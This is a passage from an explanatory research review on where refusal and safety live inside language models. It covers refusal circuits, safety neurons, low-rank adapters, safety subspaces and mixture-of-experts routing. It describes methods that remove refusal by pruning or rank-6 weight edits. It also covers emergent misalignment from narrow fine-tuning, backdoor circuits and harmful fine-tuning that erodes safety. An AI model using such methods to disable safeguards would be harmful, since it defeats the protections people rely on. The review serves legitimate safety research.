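| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61% | 1% | 23% | 33% | 89% | 64% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36% | 1% | 42% | 42% | 88% | 35% |

The Llama result is the clearest. Random damage lowered refusal somewhat but did not change the share of unsafe answers, while removing the circuit nearly doubled that share. In Qwen, random damage alone removed more than half of the refusals, so refusal there seems to be fragile in general and less of the effect is due to the circuit. The comparison also uses one random draw per model.

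Yu and colleagues then used SFT to train Llama-3-8B on refusals and extracted a circuit at successive checkpoints (saved copies of the model during training), starting each search from the previous circuit. They measured overlap as the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in either. Overlap between neighbouring checkpoints fell from 98% at the start to 78% after 20 checkpoints. The base model's circuit had about 60% overlap with those found after several steps of training. For circuits of equal size, this means that each shares three quarters of its neurons with the other, so training seems to reuse part of the base model's circuit while steadily replacing other neurons.

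But starting each search from the previous answer biases it toward finding a similar circuit. Independent searches on a single checkpoint found circuits that overlapped by only 26% on average, so much of the apparent continuity could come from the starting point. Some of the apparent drift could also be noise, and repeating the warm-started search on an unchanged checkpoint would show how much.

### Does the mask find refusal or build it?

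Choosing which of a million parts of a network to turn off is a form of training. If the network has suitable parts, this process might produce a model that refuses, even if those parts never worked together that way in the intact model.

One result in *SafeEvo* points in this direction. The intact Llama refused 48% of the harmful prompts, while its circuit refused all of them. A circuit that faithfully reproduced the base model's refusals would refuse roughly the same prompts as the base model and no others. Other components may normally suppress the circuit, and isolating it may remove that suppression, but a mask optimised to produce refusals would give the same result.

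Harmless requests would test whether the isolated circuit recognises harm or simply produces refusals. If it refuses to explain how to bake bread, it isn't recognising harm. Yu and colleagues report its refusals only on harmful prompts. The training objective also gives no reason to expect the circuit to refuse only harmful requests, since every prompt in the search was harmful and a circuit that refused everything would have scored perfectly.

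An earlier project by some of the same researchers shows that the check is feasible. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) applied learned masks to models with a backdoor, a planted behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off. The loss penalised the circuit for showing the behaviour on prompts without the trigger. The circuits they found for one backdoor showed the behaviour on every prompt with the trigger and on almost none without it. For ordinary safety in chat models, though, they scored the isolated circuit only by how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful prompts. A network that produced gibberish would also pass that test. They ran into this problem in a backdoor experiment, where a cruder version of the mask reduced the attack's success rate to zero but also reduced the model's score on a mathematics test from 72% to zero.

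Removal is harder to explain away, because the base Llama without its circuit gave unsafe answers to 91% of HarmBench prompts, which a collapsed network could hardly do. Still, the second term of the loss trained the remainder to comply, so the search was optimising for this outcome. A useful control would be to optimise a mask, with the same number of prompts and updates, for some behaviour that the base model never shows. If the control worked equally well, the success of the refusal mask would be weak evidence about what pretraining had left in place, whereas failure would make the case for a real refusal circuit in the base model much stronger.

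### Where might a base model have learned to refuse?

The base models of Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B could have learned to refuse during pretraining, by predicting transcripts in which an earlier chatbot refused. Both models date from 2024, by which time chatbots had been public for more than a year and people had posted a great many conversations with them online. This explanation is plausible but untested, because neither Du and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues measured how many such conversations the pretraining data contained.

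Differences in prompts may help explain why the papers report different results. Arditi and colleagues wrote that base models do not refuse, while Du and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 21% for Llama-3.1-8B and Yu and colleagues measured about half for Llama-3-8B. Du and colleagues labelled the turns of the conversation as user and assistant, and Yu and colleagues used each model's chat format when they searched for circuits. A refusal is a reasonable guess at what comes next in text that looks like a chatbot transcript. Arditi and colleagues gave their base models only the instruction and a new line, and they remark that a base model might well continue a question with another question.

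If base models learn to refuse from chatbot transcripts in their pretraining data, the parts that refusal uses would still be in the base model, but that fact would be much less interesting. The reuse hypothesis is that pretraining on related content, such as descriptions of crimes or arguments about right and wrong, builds parts that safety training later uses. A base model that had copied refusals from another company's chatbot would already have had a diluted form of safety training, which fine-tuning would only continue. A base model could also learn something about refusing without any chatbots, because people decline requests in ordinary writing. Researchers could test whether transcripts are the source by examining base models whose training text predates chatbots or excludes their output.

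This objection applies less to the harmfulness representation. Different text follows a request for a bomb recipe than a request for a cake recipe, so distinguishing the two helps a model predict what comes next. The evidence that base models represent harmfulness is therefore stronger than the evidence that they have a refusal mechanism of their own.

### Safety neurons

Other researchers look for individual "safety neurons", usually in models that have already been through safety training. The usual ways of selecting these neurons can't show whether they did the same job before alignment. In *SafeSeek*, Yu and colleagues describe a method by Chen and colleagues that ranks neurons by how differently they activate in an aligned model and an unaligned one, which biases it against finding neurons that did the same thing all along. Another method, by Zhao and colleagues, selects neurons that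 are active on harmful requests and quiet on harmless ones. It could in principle answer the question if researchers applied it separately to a base model and its aligned version and compared the two lists.

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) used a similar contrast in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*. They chose MLP neurons whose activations differed strongly and reliably between harmful and harmless requests. Amplifying the neurons found with English prompts reduced harmful answers in several other languages, so the neurons have some causal influence. But this is again evidence about where safety is located after alignment.

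GPT-2 medium's toxic neurons remain after DPO, which is the closest thing to a before-and-after result at the level of neurons. But these neurons produce the unwanted text, so their persistence doesn't show that a base model already contains neurons for refusing to write it.

### One place or several?

An overlap of 26% between independent searches is well above chance. It means that each of two equal-sized circuits shares about 41% of its neurons with the other, whereas random selections of less than 1% of the neurons would overlap by less than 1%. However, Yu and colleagues suggest that the shared neurons may serve basic language abilities rather than refusal in particular.

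They take the low overlap to mean that the model implements refusal redundantly, in several circuits that can each produce it alone. If that were true of the intact model, refusal should survive the removal of one circuit, but in their removal experiment it fell to almost nothing. Perhaps refusal depends on the neurons that the circuits share, and the rest of each circuit is interchangeable. Or perhaps each search builds its own route to a refusal from whatever neurons it happens to keep, which would bring back the objection about construction. Removing only the shared neurons would help to decide between these explanations. If refusal disappeared, there would be a common core, and one could then test whether fine-tuning preserves it while the rest changes.

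Results on aligned models also suggest that refusal can fail in more than one place. In *SafeSeek*, Yu and colleagues report that removing 0.32% of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised the share of harmful requests that got unsafe answers from 0.8% to 96.1%. Removing a different set, consisting of 3.03% of the attention heads and 0.79% of the neurons, raised it to 96.9%. Removing only attention heads, nearly 9% of them, raised it to 60.2%. These removals may disrupt the same pathway at different points, so they don't prove that separate refusal circuits exist.

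The location also varies with the input. Liang and colleagues found that the safety neurons for languages with plenty of training data overlapped more with one another than with those for languages with little. Amplifying the English safety neurons worked better in some languages than in others, which they attributed to this difference in overlap. A developer who found the parts of the model involved in refusing in English, and checked that they were there before alignment, would still not know which parts are involved in a language with little training data.

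## What do low-rank adapters show about the size and place of a safety update?

Researchers who search for refusal circuits start from a trained model and look for the parts it needs. Another approach is to restrict the training and see whether the behaviour still appears. LoRA does this by limiting the number of directions in which an update can act. At rank 1 its two thin matrices are just vectors, a and b, and the layer's output becomes

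new output = Wx + (a · x) b

The adapter measures how much of the input x lies along a and adds b scaled by that amount. With a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 2), it adds 3 × (0, 2) = (0, 6) when the input is (3, 5) and nothing when the input is (0, 5).

If training such an adapter produces a behaviour, then a very simple change is enough to produce it. Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, may still make a different change. The behaviour also may not sit in the adapted layer. The researcher chose that layer, and b has an effect only because later layers respond to it, as in the toy network, where the one changed weight acted through an unchanged neuron further on. A low-rank change isn't necessarily small, either. The rank-1 setting in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) uses a scaling factor of 256 to strengthen its single direction, compared with 64 for the rank-32 adapters.

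### Removing what refusal needs

Early evidence that safety depends on a small part of the weights came from deleting weights, not from training adapters. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for parts of Llama2-7B-chat and Llama2-13B-chat that refusal needs and general ability does not. They gave each weight the score

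importance = |weight × gradient of the loss for that weight|

which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. They computed the score once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instruction-following. Then they deleted the weights that ranked high for refusal, except those that also ranked high for ordinary use.

Deleting less than 3% of the weights in the 7B model made nearly all harmful requests succeed, while average accuracy on six standard tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. The accuracy figure matters because an attack counted as successful if the answer lacked the usual refusal phrases, so even gibberish would count. Guessing would score about 37.5% on average, since the tests offer two or four possible answers, so an accuracy just above 50% would still mean a considerable loss of ability.

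A second version of the experiment worked with directions instead of single weights, and its result is cleaner. For each matrix W, Wei and colleagues found the output directions that matter most for refusals and those that matter most for ordinary answers. They then subtracted from W

(I − Πᵤ) Πₛ W

where Πₛ projects onto the safety directions and Πᵤ onto the utility directions. Suppose the safety direction is (0.8, 0.6), the utility direction is (1, 0) and the matrix's output is (1, 1). The part of the output along the safety direction is 1.4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.12, 0.84). Taking out whatever lies along the utility direction leaves (0, 0.84), so the edited output is (1, 0.16). The coordinate that ordinary answers use has not changed.

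When the edit used 6 safety directions and protected 96 utility directions, out of 4,096, the model complied with plain harmful requests 71% of the time and with those that had an adversarial suffix 97% of the time. An edit of rank 6 or less in each matrix was therefore enough to remove most refusals without reducing accuracy, which stayed at 58%.

Without the protection, removing only the most important safety direction from each matrix cut accuracy to 38%, about what guessing would give. The directions that matter most for refusing also matter for producing sensible text, and Wei and colleagues isolated their small region by setting this shared part aside. The overlap was smaller in MLP layers than in attention layers.

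The isolated region also doesn't contain everything that refusal depends on. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on ordinary instructions while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores. After 100 examples, harmful requests succeeded 94% of the time with nothing frozen and 89% with 67% of the weights frozen. Freezing helped more with only 10 examples, lowering the success rate from 53% to 23%. They suggest that fine-tuning opens new pathways around the old mechanism.

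### What safety training changes

Deleting weights from a finished model reveals little about how safety training changed them. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, measured that change directly in a small transformer trained on synthetic data. Each prompt combined a task with some text to perform it on. Whether a prompt was unsafe depended on the combination, just as "design a bomb" is unsafe but "design a bicycle" and a history of bombs are not. Safety training taught the model to answer unsafe combinations with a single "null" token. The team compared SFT, DPO and unlearning, which also lowers the probability of the unwanted answers.

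They then subtracted the old weights from the new in the first MLP matrix of the last two layers. The difference, ΔW, had a strong effect on unsafe prompts and hardly any on safe ones. Its output lay mostly in directions that the original matrix could not produce. In the rank-1 formula, a corresponds to the unsafe prompts and b to the new output directions. As a result, the activations of unsafe prompts moved away from those of safe prompts and became more aligned with each other. A single direction then accounted for nearly 62% of the variance among unsafe prompts, compared with 12% among safe ones.

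The finding about new output directions needs a baseline, because even a random update would lie mostly in such directions. The first matrix of an MLP usually has about four times as many outputs as inputs, so its outputs cannot cover most of the output space. Jain and colleagues compared the safety update with one from ordinary instruction tuning, which lay in those directions much less. This comparison is better evidence than the raw figure.

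They also tested ΔW causally by setting the weights to W + αΔW. Raising α above 1 made the SFT model more resistant to attacks without hurting its performance on safe prompts. Successful attacks worked by producing activations like those of safe prompts, on which ΔW had little effect.

This partly supports the reuse hypothesis. The update relies on a difference between safe and unsafe prompts that is already present in the layer's input, but it makes the layer produce an output it did not produce before. The team found similar patterns when they compared Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with their chat versions. However, those comparisons reflect all the training done after pretraining, so they can't isolate the effect of safety training as the small-model experiment does.

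In GPT-2 medium, DPO left the neurons that promote toxic words in place, and Lee and colleagues explained how such a small update could suppress them. Much of the effect came from neurons in earlier layers that were inactive on the toxic prompts. An inactive neuron in GPT-2 has a small negative activation rather than an activation of exactly zero. DPO moved the output vectors of many such neurons slightly *against* the direction that avoids toxicity, and the negative activations reversed the sign of these shifts. For example, a neuron with an activation of −0.1 whose output vector shifts by −0.02 contributes +0.002, and a thousand such neurons contribute 2. Together, these contributions moved the residual stream at layer 19 in a fairly consistent direction.

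Undoing the effect took far fewer neurons. Lee and colleagues multiplied the input vectors of seven toxic neurons by 10, which raised the toxicity score from 0.208 to 0.458 without reducing fluency. The model before safety training scored 0.453. The size of the edit that undoes safety training is therefore a poor guide to how widely the training changed the model. This is also a reason not to interpret Wei and colleagues' 3% as the size of the original safety update.

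Lee and colleagues suspect that the change is spread out because DPO pulls the model towards the original, which discourages large changes to any one weight. Jain, Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on synthetic tasks, which normally lacks this pull, added localised "wrappers" in late layers. If Lee and colleagues are right, the training objective, as well as the pretrained network, affects where the change goes.

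### One direction can make a model misbehave broadly

The best-known rank-1 results concern the loss of good behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code also gave misaligned answers, such as praise for dictators, to questions unrelated to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) recounts that Turner and colleagues and Soligo and colleagues showed, also in 2025, that a single rank-1 adapter can produce this effect. A model with billions of weights can thus acquire a broad disposition through a change with one input direction and one output direction.

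Separately trained models also seem to converge on a similar shift in activations. Soligo and colleagues found this in 2025, and Nadaf (2026) measured it against a stricter baseline in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Nadaf used three of Turner and colleagues' adapters for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. After Nadaf removed what all fine-tuning had in common, the similarity of the three shifts was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. It stayed between 0.84 and 0.94 across the 24 layers measured. Because the shared direction appears so consistently at so many depths, there is little reason to assign the disposition to one layer.

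Nadaf also looked for this structure before the harmful training. He ran the same answer through the untouched model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Since the answer was identical, any difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf kept the four main directions of difference for each of four topics. Their average overlap across topics was 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

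These directions helped cause the misalignment. Removing them from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding them to the model before this fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is stronger evidence for reuse than a direction found only after training, but the experiment started from an instruction-tuned model, so it can't show that pretraining built the structure.

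Two other results from 2026 make a contribution from pretraining more plausible. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted how well aligned a model's answers to the evaluation questions would be after narrow fine-tuning, using activations on those questions recorded before it. This worked with activations from the pretrained model as well as from its instruction-tuned version. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) took a misalignment direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining, which made the second model broadly misaligned.

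The same work gives the clearest reason not to treat an adapter as a small version of full fine-tuning. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code both ways, with the same data, starting weights and prompt format. A rank-32 adapter made the model broadly misaligned, but full fine-tuning did not. With a rank-1 adapter, the model's activations moved towards the misalignment direction, with a cosine similarity of +0.17. Under full fine-tuning they moved away from it, at −0.10, which did not happen with any adapter they trained. Perhaps an adapter has too little capacity to learn "write insecure code" as a separate habit, so training changes the model's general character instead, but this is only a guess. Nadaf notes that full fine-tuning did produce broad misalignment in a 7B model trained on more openly harmful data.

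The effect is also less dependable than the headline results suggest. Nadaf's own models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, no more than models trained on the same code presented as teaching material (4.5% to 8.0%). *An Emergent Mirage*, which uses rank-1 and rank-32 adapters, also questions how robust the effect is.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, examined more kinds of narrow fine-tuning, including training on false facts and on a hidden preference. They trained a dictionary of features on the activations of each model before and after fine-tuning, and one or two features usually dominated the change. That fits the rank-1 results. But they built each dictionary on one layer, normally in the middle of the network, so their results don't show whether the change is also concentrated in a few layers. All ten of their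 models had also been trained on something deliberately narrow, unlike models given ordinary safety training.

### The case against a safety subspace

If safety training acts in few directions, a developer could try to protect those directions during later fine-tuning or filter harmful changes out of them, as several proposed defences do. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption behind these defences on five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters.

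The researchers subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version, ranked the directions of the difference by size, and took the largest as a candidate safety subspace. They built a second candidate by training the base models only on safe responses. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful instructions with answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay in a candidate subspace. A real safety subspace should capture more of the harmful update than of the maths update.

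It captured the same share of both, and no more than random directions did. The effects on behaviour did differ, as the scores with a quarter of the directions show. Harmfulness is scored from 1 to 5, and "random" means directions from a random matrix.

| Aligned model | Maths accuracy, before → full update | Top quarter | Random quarter | Harmfulness, before → full update | Top quarter | Random quarter |
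|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.05 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

In Llama-3.2 1B, the top directions preserved 35% of the gain in maths and 39% of the rise in harmfulness, about twice as much as random directions did (17% and 20%). Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update in these directions has a large effect, whether helpful or harmful.

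The larger models fit this pattern less well. In Llama-2 7B, the top directions preserved 40% of the maths gain and 36% of the harmfulness, while random directions preserved 30% and 10%. The two larger Qwen models show a similar tendency. Differences of about a point in maths accuracy are within sampling error, so this is weak evidence for a safety-specific component. Still, the scores don't support the claim that the top directions amplify both kinds of behaviour equally in every model.

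In the next experiment, which was closer to what a defender would do, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update inside the candidate subspace. Harmfulness fell, but so did maths accuracy. Removing the top directions reduced harmfulness at about the same rate as removing random ones and lowered accuracy more, so random deletion would have been the better defence.

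Perhaps the safety subspace exists but the largest alignment changes are the wrong place to look. To check, the team compared the main directions of the maths, harmful and alignment updates with one another. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two subspaces of k₁ and k₂ dimensions, the overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. Two planes that share one axis and are otherwise perpendicular score 0.5, while random planes in a space of 100 dimensions average 0.02. If alignment and harmful training pushed the same safety mechanism in opposite directions, their updates should overlap most. They never did, in any layer of any model. The strongest overlap was between the maths and harmful updates.

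Those two updates started from the same aligned model and used the same training recipe, which could make them similar regardless of content. That explanation fails for the models trained only on safe responses, where the maths update overlapped most with the safety update. The weight tests showed the same pattern in a model that had learned safety through DPO. The gradient argument implies some overlap in any case, since all these tasks use mostly the same active components.

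In the last test, Ponkshe and colleagues ran 5,000 maths prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through the models and compared the main directions of the resulting activations. The directions for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for the maths set. They conclude from this and the weight tests that safety is "not linearly separable" in language models.

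The activation test doesn't support such a broad statement. Suppose maths prompts produce the activations (5, 1) and (−5, 1), and harmful prompts produce (5, −1) and (−5, −1). Both sets vary mostly along the first coordinate, and their main directions are identical, so the overlap is 1. Yet the sign of the second coordinate always distinguishes them. Two sets of activations can share a subspace and still occupy different positions within it, and a refusal direction measures position because it is a difference between averages. The finding is therefore compatible with the success of probes and refusal directions, but it is evidence against a subspace that only harmful prompts use.

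### Low-rank is not the same as separable

The rank of an update is the number of independent directions in which it acts. Its separability depends on whether other behaviours use those directions. Suppose refusal acts along (0.6, 0.8) and arithmetic uses the second coordinate. Refusal then has rank one, but deleting it changes the input to arithmetic. An update that acts in a hundred directions used by no other behaviour would be separable but not low-rank.

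Defences that protect a "safety subspace" rely on the assumption that if the alignment update can be described with few directions, only safety uses those directions. Ponkshe and colleagues' results are good evidence against that assumption. They do not contradict the rank-1 adapter experiments, which showed that few directions suffice for the update but did not test what else those directions do.

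Wei and colleagues' work supports both sides. Their most important safety direction overlapped so much with general ability that removing it wrecked the model, as Ponkshe and colleagues would predict. But after they subtracted the shared part, a remainder of at most six directions per matrix still controlled most refusals. Ponkshe and colleagues did not look for such a remainder. Their smallest subspace contained 1% of the available directions, or about 40 in a matrix of width 4,096, and they chose directions by how much alignment had changed them rather than by their effect on refusal. They could easily have missed a safety-specific part of rank six.

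The two teams' tasks also differed in difficulty. Breaking the pathway at one point is enough to switch off refusal, but a defender who wants to prevent harmful learning during a later update has to control every route by which the model could learn it. The failure of freezing suggests that there are many such routes.

Nadaf's persona directions are the clearest case of a low-rank structure that is hard to isolate. Removing them during training prevented broad misalignment, but the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. That loss is partly an artifact of the measurement, which scored both behaviours on the same alignment scale. The attempts to edit the weights provide stronger evidence. Preventing the weights from updating along the same directions left misalignment at 26.6%, against 26.7% without the restriction. In the finished adapters, the component along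 those directions made up only 0.3% of the weight change, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment. The directions that control the behaviour in the activations therefore gave almost no indication of which weights to edit.

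## In mixture-of-experts models, does refusal sit in the router or in the experts?

In a dense model, each layer has one large feed-forward block, and researchers have to search inside it for the neurons or directions behind refusal. An MoE layer is already divided into experts, and researchers can easily record which ones the router selects, so they can ask more concretely where refusal is located. The router might send harmful requests to experts that specialise in refusal, or to the experts that usually handle the topic, which have learned to refuse harmful requests. Most of the evidence favours the second possibility, although part of the refusal signal seems to bypass the experts altogether.

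### What each account predicts

Suppose two people ask how to open a locked door, one to burgle a house and the other because they have lost the key to their own. If the model has special refusal experts, the router should route the two requests differently in at least some layers. It should also send the burglary request to some of the same experts as a request for help with tax fraud. If topic experts have learned to refuse, both questions about locks should pass through much the same experts, but the experts' outputs should differ.

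The router's arithmetic allows either outcome. If wₑ is the row of the router's matrix that scores expert e, and r is the average shift in the token's vector x from harmless to harmful requests, the expert's score shifts by

wₑ · r

With wₑ = (2, 0) and r = (0, 3), the shift is zero, so harmfulness does not affect this expert's score. If the router selects the expert, the expert still receives x with the harm signal in it and can respond to that signal. The residual stream can therefore represent harmfulness clearly without changing the routing. With wₑ = (2, 1), the score rises by 3, and harmful requests become more likely to reach the expert.

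In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found that routing follows the topic of a request far more than its intent or whether the model refuses. Routing diverged by 0.10 between harmful requests and harmless rewrites on the same topic, compared with 0.23 to 0.24 within random pairs of requests that were both harmful or both harmless.

This is good evidence against wholesale rerouting of harmful requests. It doesn't rule out a few refusal experts, as the paper acknowledges, because the measure is an average over all layers. The divergence in any one layer can't exceed 1, so completely changing the experts in one layer of a 32-layer model would add at most about 0.03 to the average.

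*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that routing reflects the geometry of the activations, not necessarily domain expertise. In GPT-OSS, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI, unrelated texts could activate exactly the same experts while the model read the prompt, and routing differed only once the model began writing out its reasoning. A study that records routing only on the prompt could miss these differences.

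### How researchers identify "safety experts"

The usual method is to count. Marbut and colleagues ran 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts through three instruction-tuned models: GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and OLMoE 1B-7B Instruct. For the last five tokens of each prompt, they recorded which expert in each layer had the highest score. An expert's frequency fₑ is the share of tokens for which it came first, and its safety score is the difference

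diffₑ = fₑ(harmful) − fₑ(harmless)

Subtracting matters because some experts are used often whatever the prompt is about. Suppose expert A comes first for 30% of tokens in harmful prompts and 29% in harmless ones, while expert B comes first for 9% and 1%. Ranking by frequency on harmful prompts alone would put A at the top, although A is used about equally in both kinds of prompt. The difference is 1 percentage point for A and 8 for B, so subtracting ranks B above A.

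Benign and harmful prompts commonly use many of the same experts. *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity* (Siddiky, Zhu and Dong, 2026) compared 500 benign and 500 malicious prompts in five MoE models and found that the two groups shared four to seven of their ten most-used experts. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) found similar overlap. Covering 80% of the routing took 174 of the model's 256 experts on harmful prompts and 176 on benign ones. Most experts served both groups, and no tiny fixed set explained the model's behaviour. However, the study used only ten prompts of each kind, so it could easily have missed small differences.

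Even the corrected count can mislead, because it considers only the top expert for each token. GPT-OSS runs four experts per token, and Marbut and colleagues found that the router barely ranks them. The top four together held 15% of the routing probability on average, compared with 12.5% under an even split among 32 experts, and the top expert had only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. The count for GPT-OSS can therefore wrongly suggest a small set of safety experts, because most experts had a difference near zero and a few had large ones.

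With scores this close, a tiny change can look like specialisation. If expert C has a probability of 0.040 and expert D 0.039 on every harmful token, and the values are reversed on every harmless one, C ranks first on 100% of harmful tokens and 0% of harmless ones. Counting only first places makes C look like a perfect safety expert, even though both experts run on every token and their routing weights hardly change. When Marbut and colleagues counted all four selected experts instead, the entropy of the selection frequencies in GPT-OSS rose by 38%. Entropy is low when a few experts account for most of the selections, so much of the apparent concentration had come from counting only the top expert.

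### How much of the refusal signal does one expert carry?

Routing counts show where tokens go but not what the experts do with them. So Marbut and colleagues computed a separate refusal direction for each expert, from the expert's own output instead of from the whole residual stream. An expert that the router rarely selects would have too few outputs for a reliable average, so they computed every expert's output for every token. As a result, some directions partly reflect tokens the expert would not normally process.

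They then measured each direction's effect on refusal as a percentage of the effect of the direction taken from a whole layer's output. When the search could choose the layer and token position, the direction from one expert recovered 78% of the whole-layer effect on average. When the layer and position had to match those of the whole-layer direction, it recovered 54%. Combining the directions from all the experts in a layer recovered 78% when the search could choose the location and 61% when it was fixed. So one expert's output can carry a large part of the refusal signal, but the best expert is often not in the layer where the whole-layer signal is most effective.

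The results behind these averages differ widely between models, and the percentages also need a correction. They compare the share of harmful requests answered under each direction, without subtracting those the unmodified model already answered. With no system prompt, the unmodified OLMoE answered 64% of harmful requests, compared with 90% under the whole-layer direction, so an expert with no influence would have scored 71%. Subtracting this baseline in every setting gives the following averages over three system prompts.

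| Model | Experts per layer | Free location, as reported | Fixed location, as reported | Free, baseline subtracted | Fixed, baseline subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 32 | 75% | 46% | 74% | 45% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 72% | 20% | 68% | −4% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 64 | 89% | 97% | 78% | 93% |

With the correction, the overall averages fall to about 73% and 45%, so the gap between free and fixed locations remains. But no single expert at the fixed location had any useful effect in Mixtral, while one expert there accounted for nearly all of the effect in OLMoE. One possible reason is that the fixed search had only 8 experts to choose from in Mixtral, compared with 32 in GPT-OSS and 64 in OLMoE, and the results rise in the same order. The free search also benefited from having more layers to choose from. Three models are too few to separate the effect of the number of candidates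 from real differences in how the models refuse.

Marbut and colleagues attribute the gap between one expert and the whole layer to refusal signal that comes from attention and earlier layers, bypassing the experts. Safety instructions in the system prompt seem to increase this signal. At the fixed location, the directions from one or all experts recovered 76% of the effect without a system prompt, but less than half when there was one. Part of this drop is again due to the baseline, since the models answered more harmful requests without a system prompt, but after subtracting the baseline, the recovered effect still falls from about 55% to roughly 40%. They suggest that experts store the refusal learned in training, while attention handles refusal that depends on the system prompt. This is plausible, but they did not measure attention's contribution separately.

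If safety experts were the source of refusal, their directions should control refusal better than those of other experts. Marbut and colleagues found this only in GPT-OSS, where the directions of experts with large routing differences did better than those of randomly chosen experts under all three system prompts. In OLMoE the two groups did about equally well, and in Mixtral the random experts did better whenever there was a system prompt. Across all experts, the correlation between diffₑ and a direction's immediate effect on refusal ranged from −0.35 to 0.32. Routing statistics helped only in GPT-OSS, which is odd because that model's apparent concentration had largely disappeared in the fuller count. Perhaps small differences in rank still carry some information about refusal there, even though the experts' weights are nearly equal.

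Marbut and colleagues offer another explanation for the weak correlations, based on a 2025 suggestion by Lai and colleagues that some experts detect harmful requests and others produce the refusal. If so, counting which experts process the prompt's tokens might mainly find the detectors. That would match dense models, which represent harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse. A simpler explanation for the success of random experts is that every expert computes its output from a residual stream that already carries the harm signal, and many may pass part of it on. Finding a direction in an expert's output that controls refusal shows that the signal is present there, but the signal may have originated much earlier.

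### Does fine-tuning move the router or the experts?

These results come from finished models. Fine-tuning could have produced them by changing which experts the router sends tokens to or by changing how the experts process those tokens, and ordinary training seems to do both.

He et al. measured changes in routing by comparing the router's probabilities before and after training, and changes in the experts' work by comparing each MoE layer's output. Ordinary SFT significantly altered the routing. Their own method, which keeps two experts permanently active, left the routing close to the base model's but changed the layers' outputs more than ordinary SFT did. So the training method, as well as the base model, affects how the change is divided between router and experts.

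Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Router Prior Bias*, counted how many of each token's original experts the router still selects after fine-tuning. They trained Moonlight-16B-A3B, a base model that selects 6 of 64 routed experts per token, on 20,000 coding examples. After ordinary SFT, the router still selected about 48% of each token's original experts, or roughly three out of six, compared with 9% expected by chance. Much of the base model's routing therefore survives, but it doesn't reliably predict exactly which experts will process a given token after training.

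Much of this movement may come from updates to lower layers, which change the router's input. If two experts have scores of 2.00 and 1.95, a slight shift in that input can swap their order even when the router's weights stay the same. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) reports that the experts selected for a token also shift as the weights change during reinforcement learning. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that freezing the router did not stabilise training satisfactorily. A developer can also deliberately divide the changes between the experts and the router, as in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), which trains selected experts with the router frozen and then trains the router.

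The best evidence that routing matters for refusal comes from later fine-tuning. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, defined a model's routing drift on a harmful request as

drift = Σ pₑ log(pₑ / qₑ), summed over the experts

where pₑ is the probability that the original safety-trained router gives expert e at the last token of the request, and qₑ is the probability after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 5,500 ordinary instruction examples. Routing of harmful requests drifted further as training went on, and the models gave more unsafe answers.

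That correlation is weak evidence of a cause, since almost any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate. Drift in this sense also doesn't necessarily mean that different experts run. If the probabilities for two selected experts change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6, the drift is 0.08, but the same two experts process the token.

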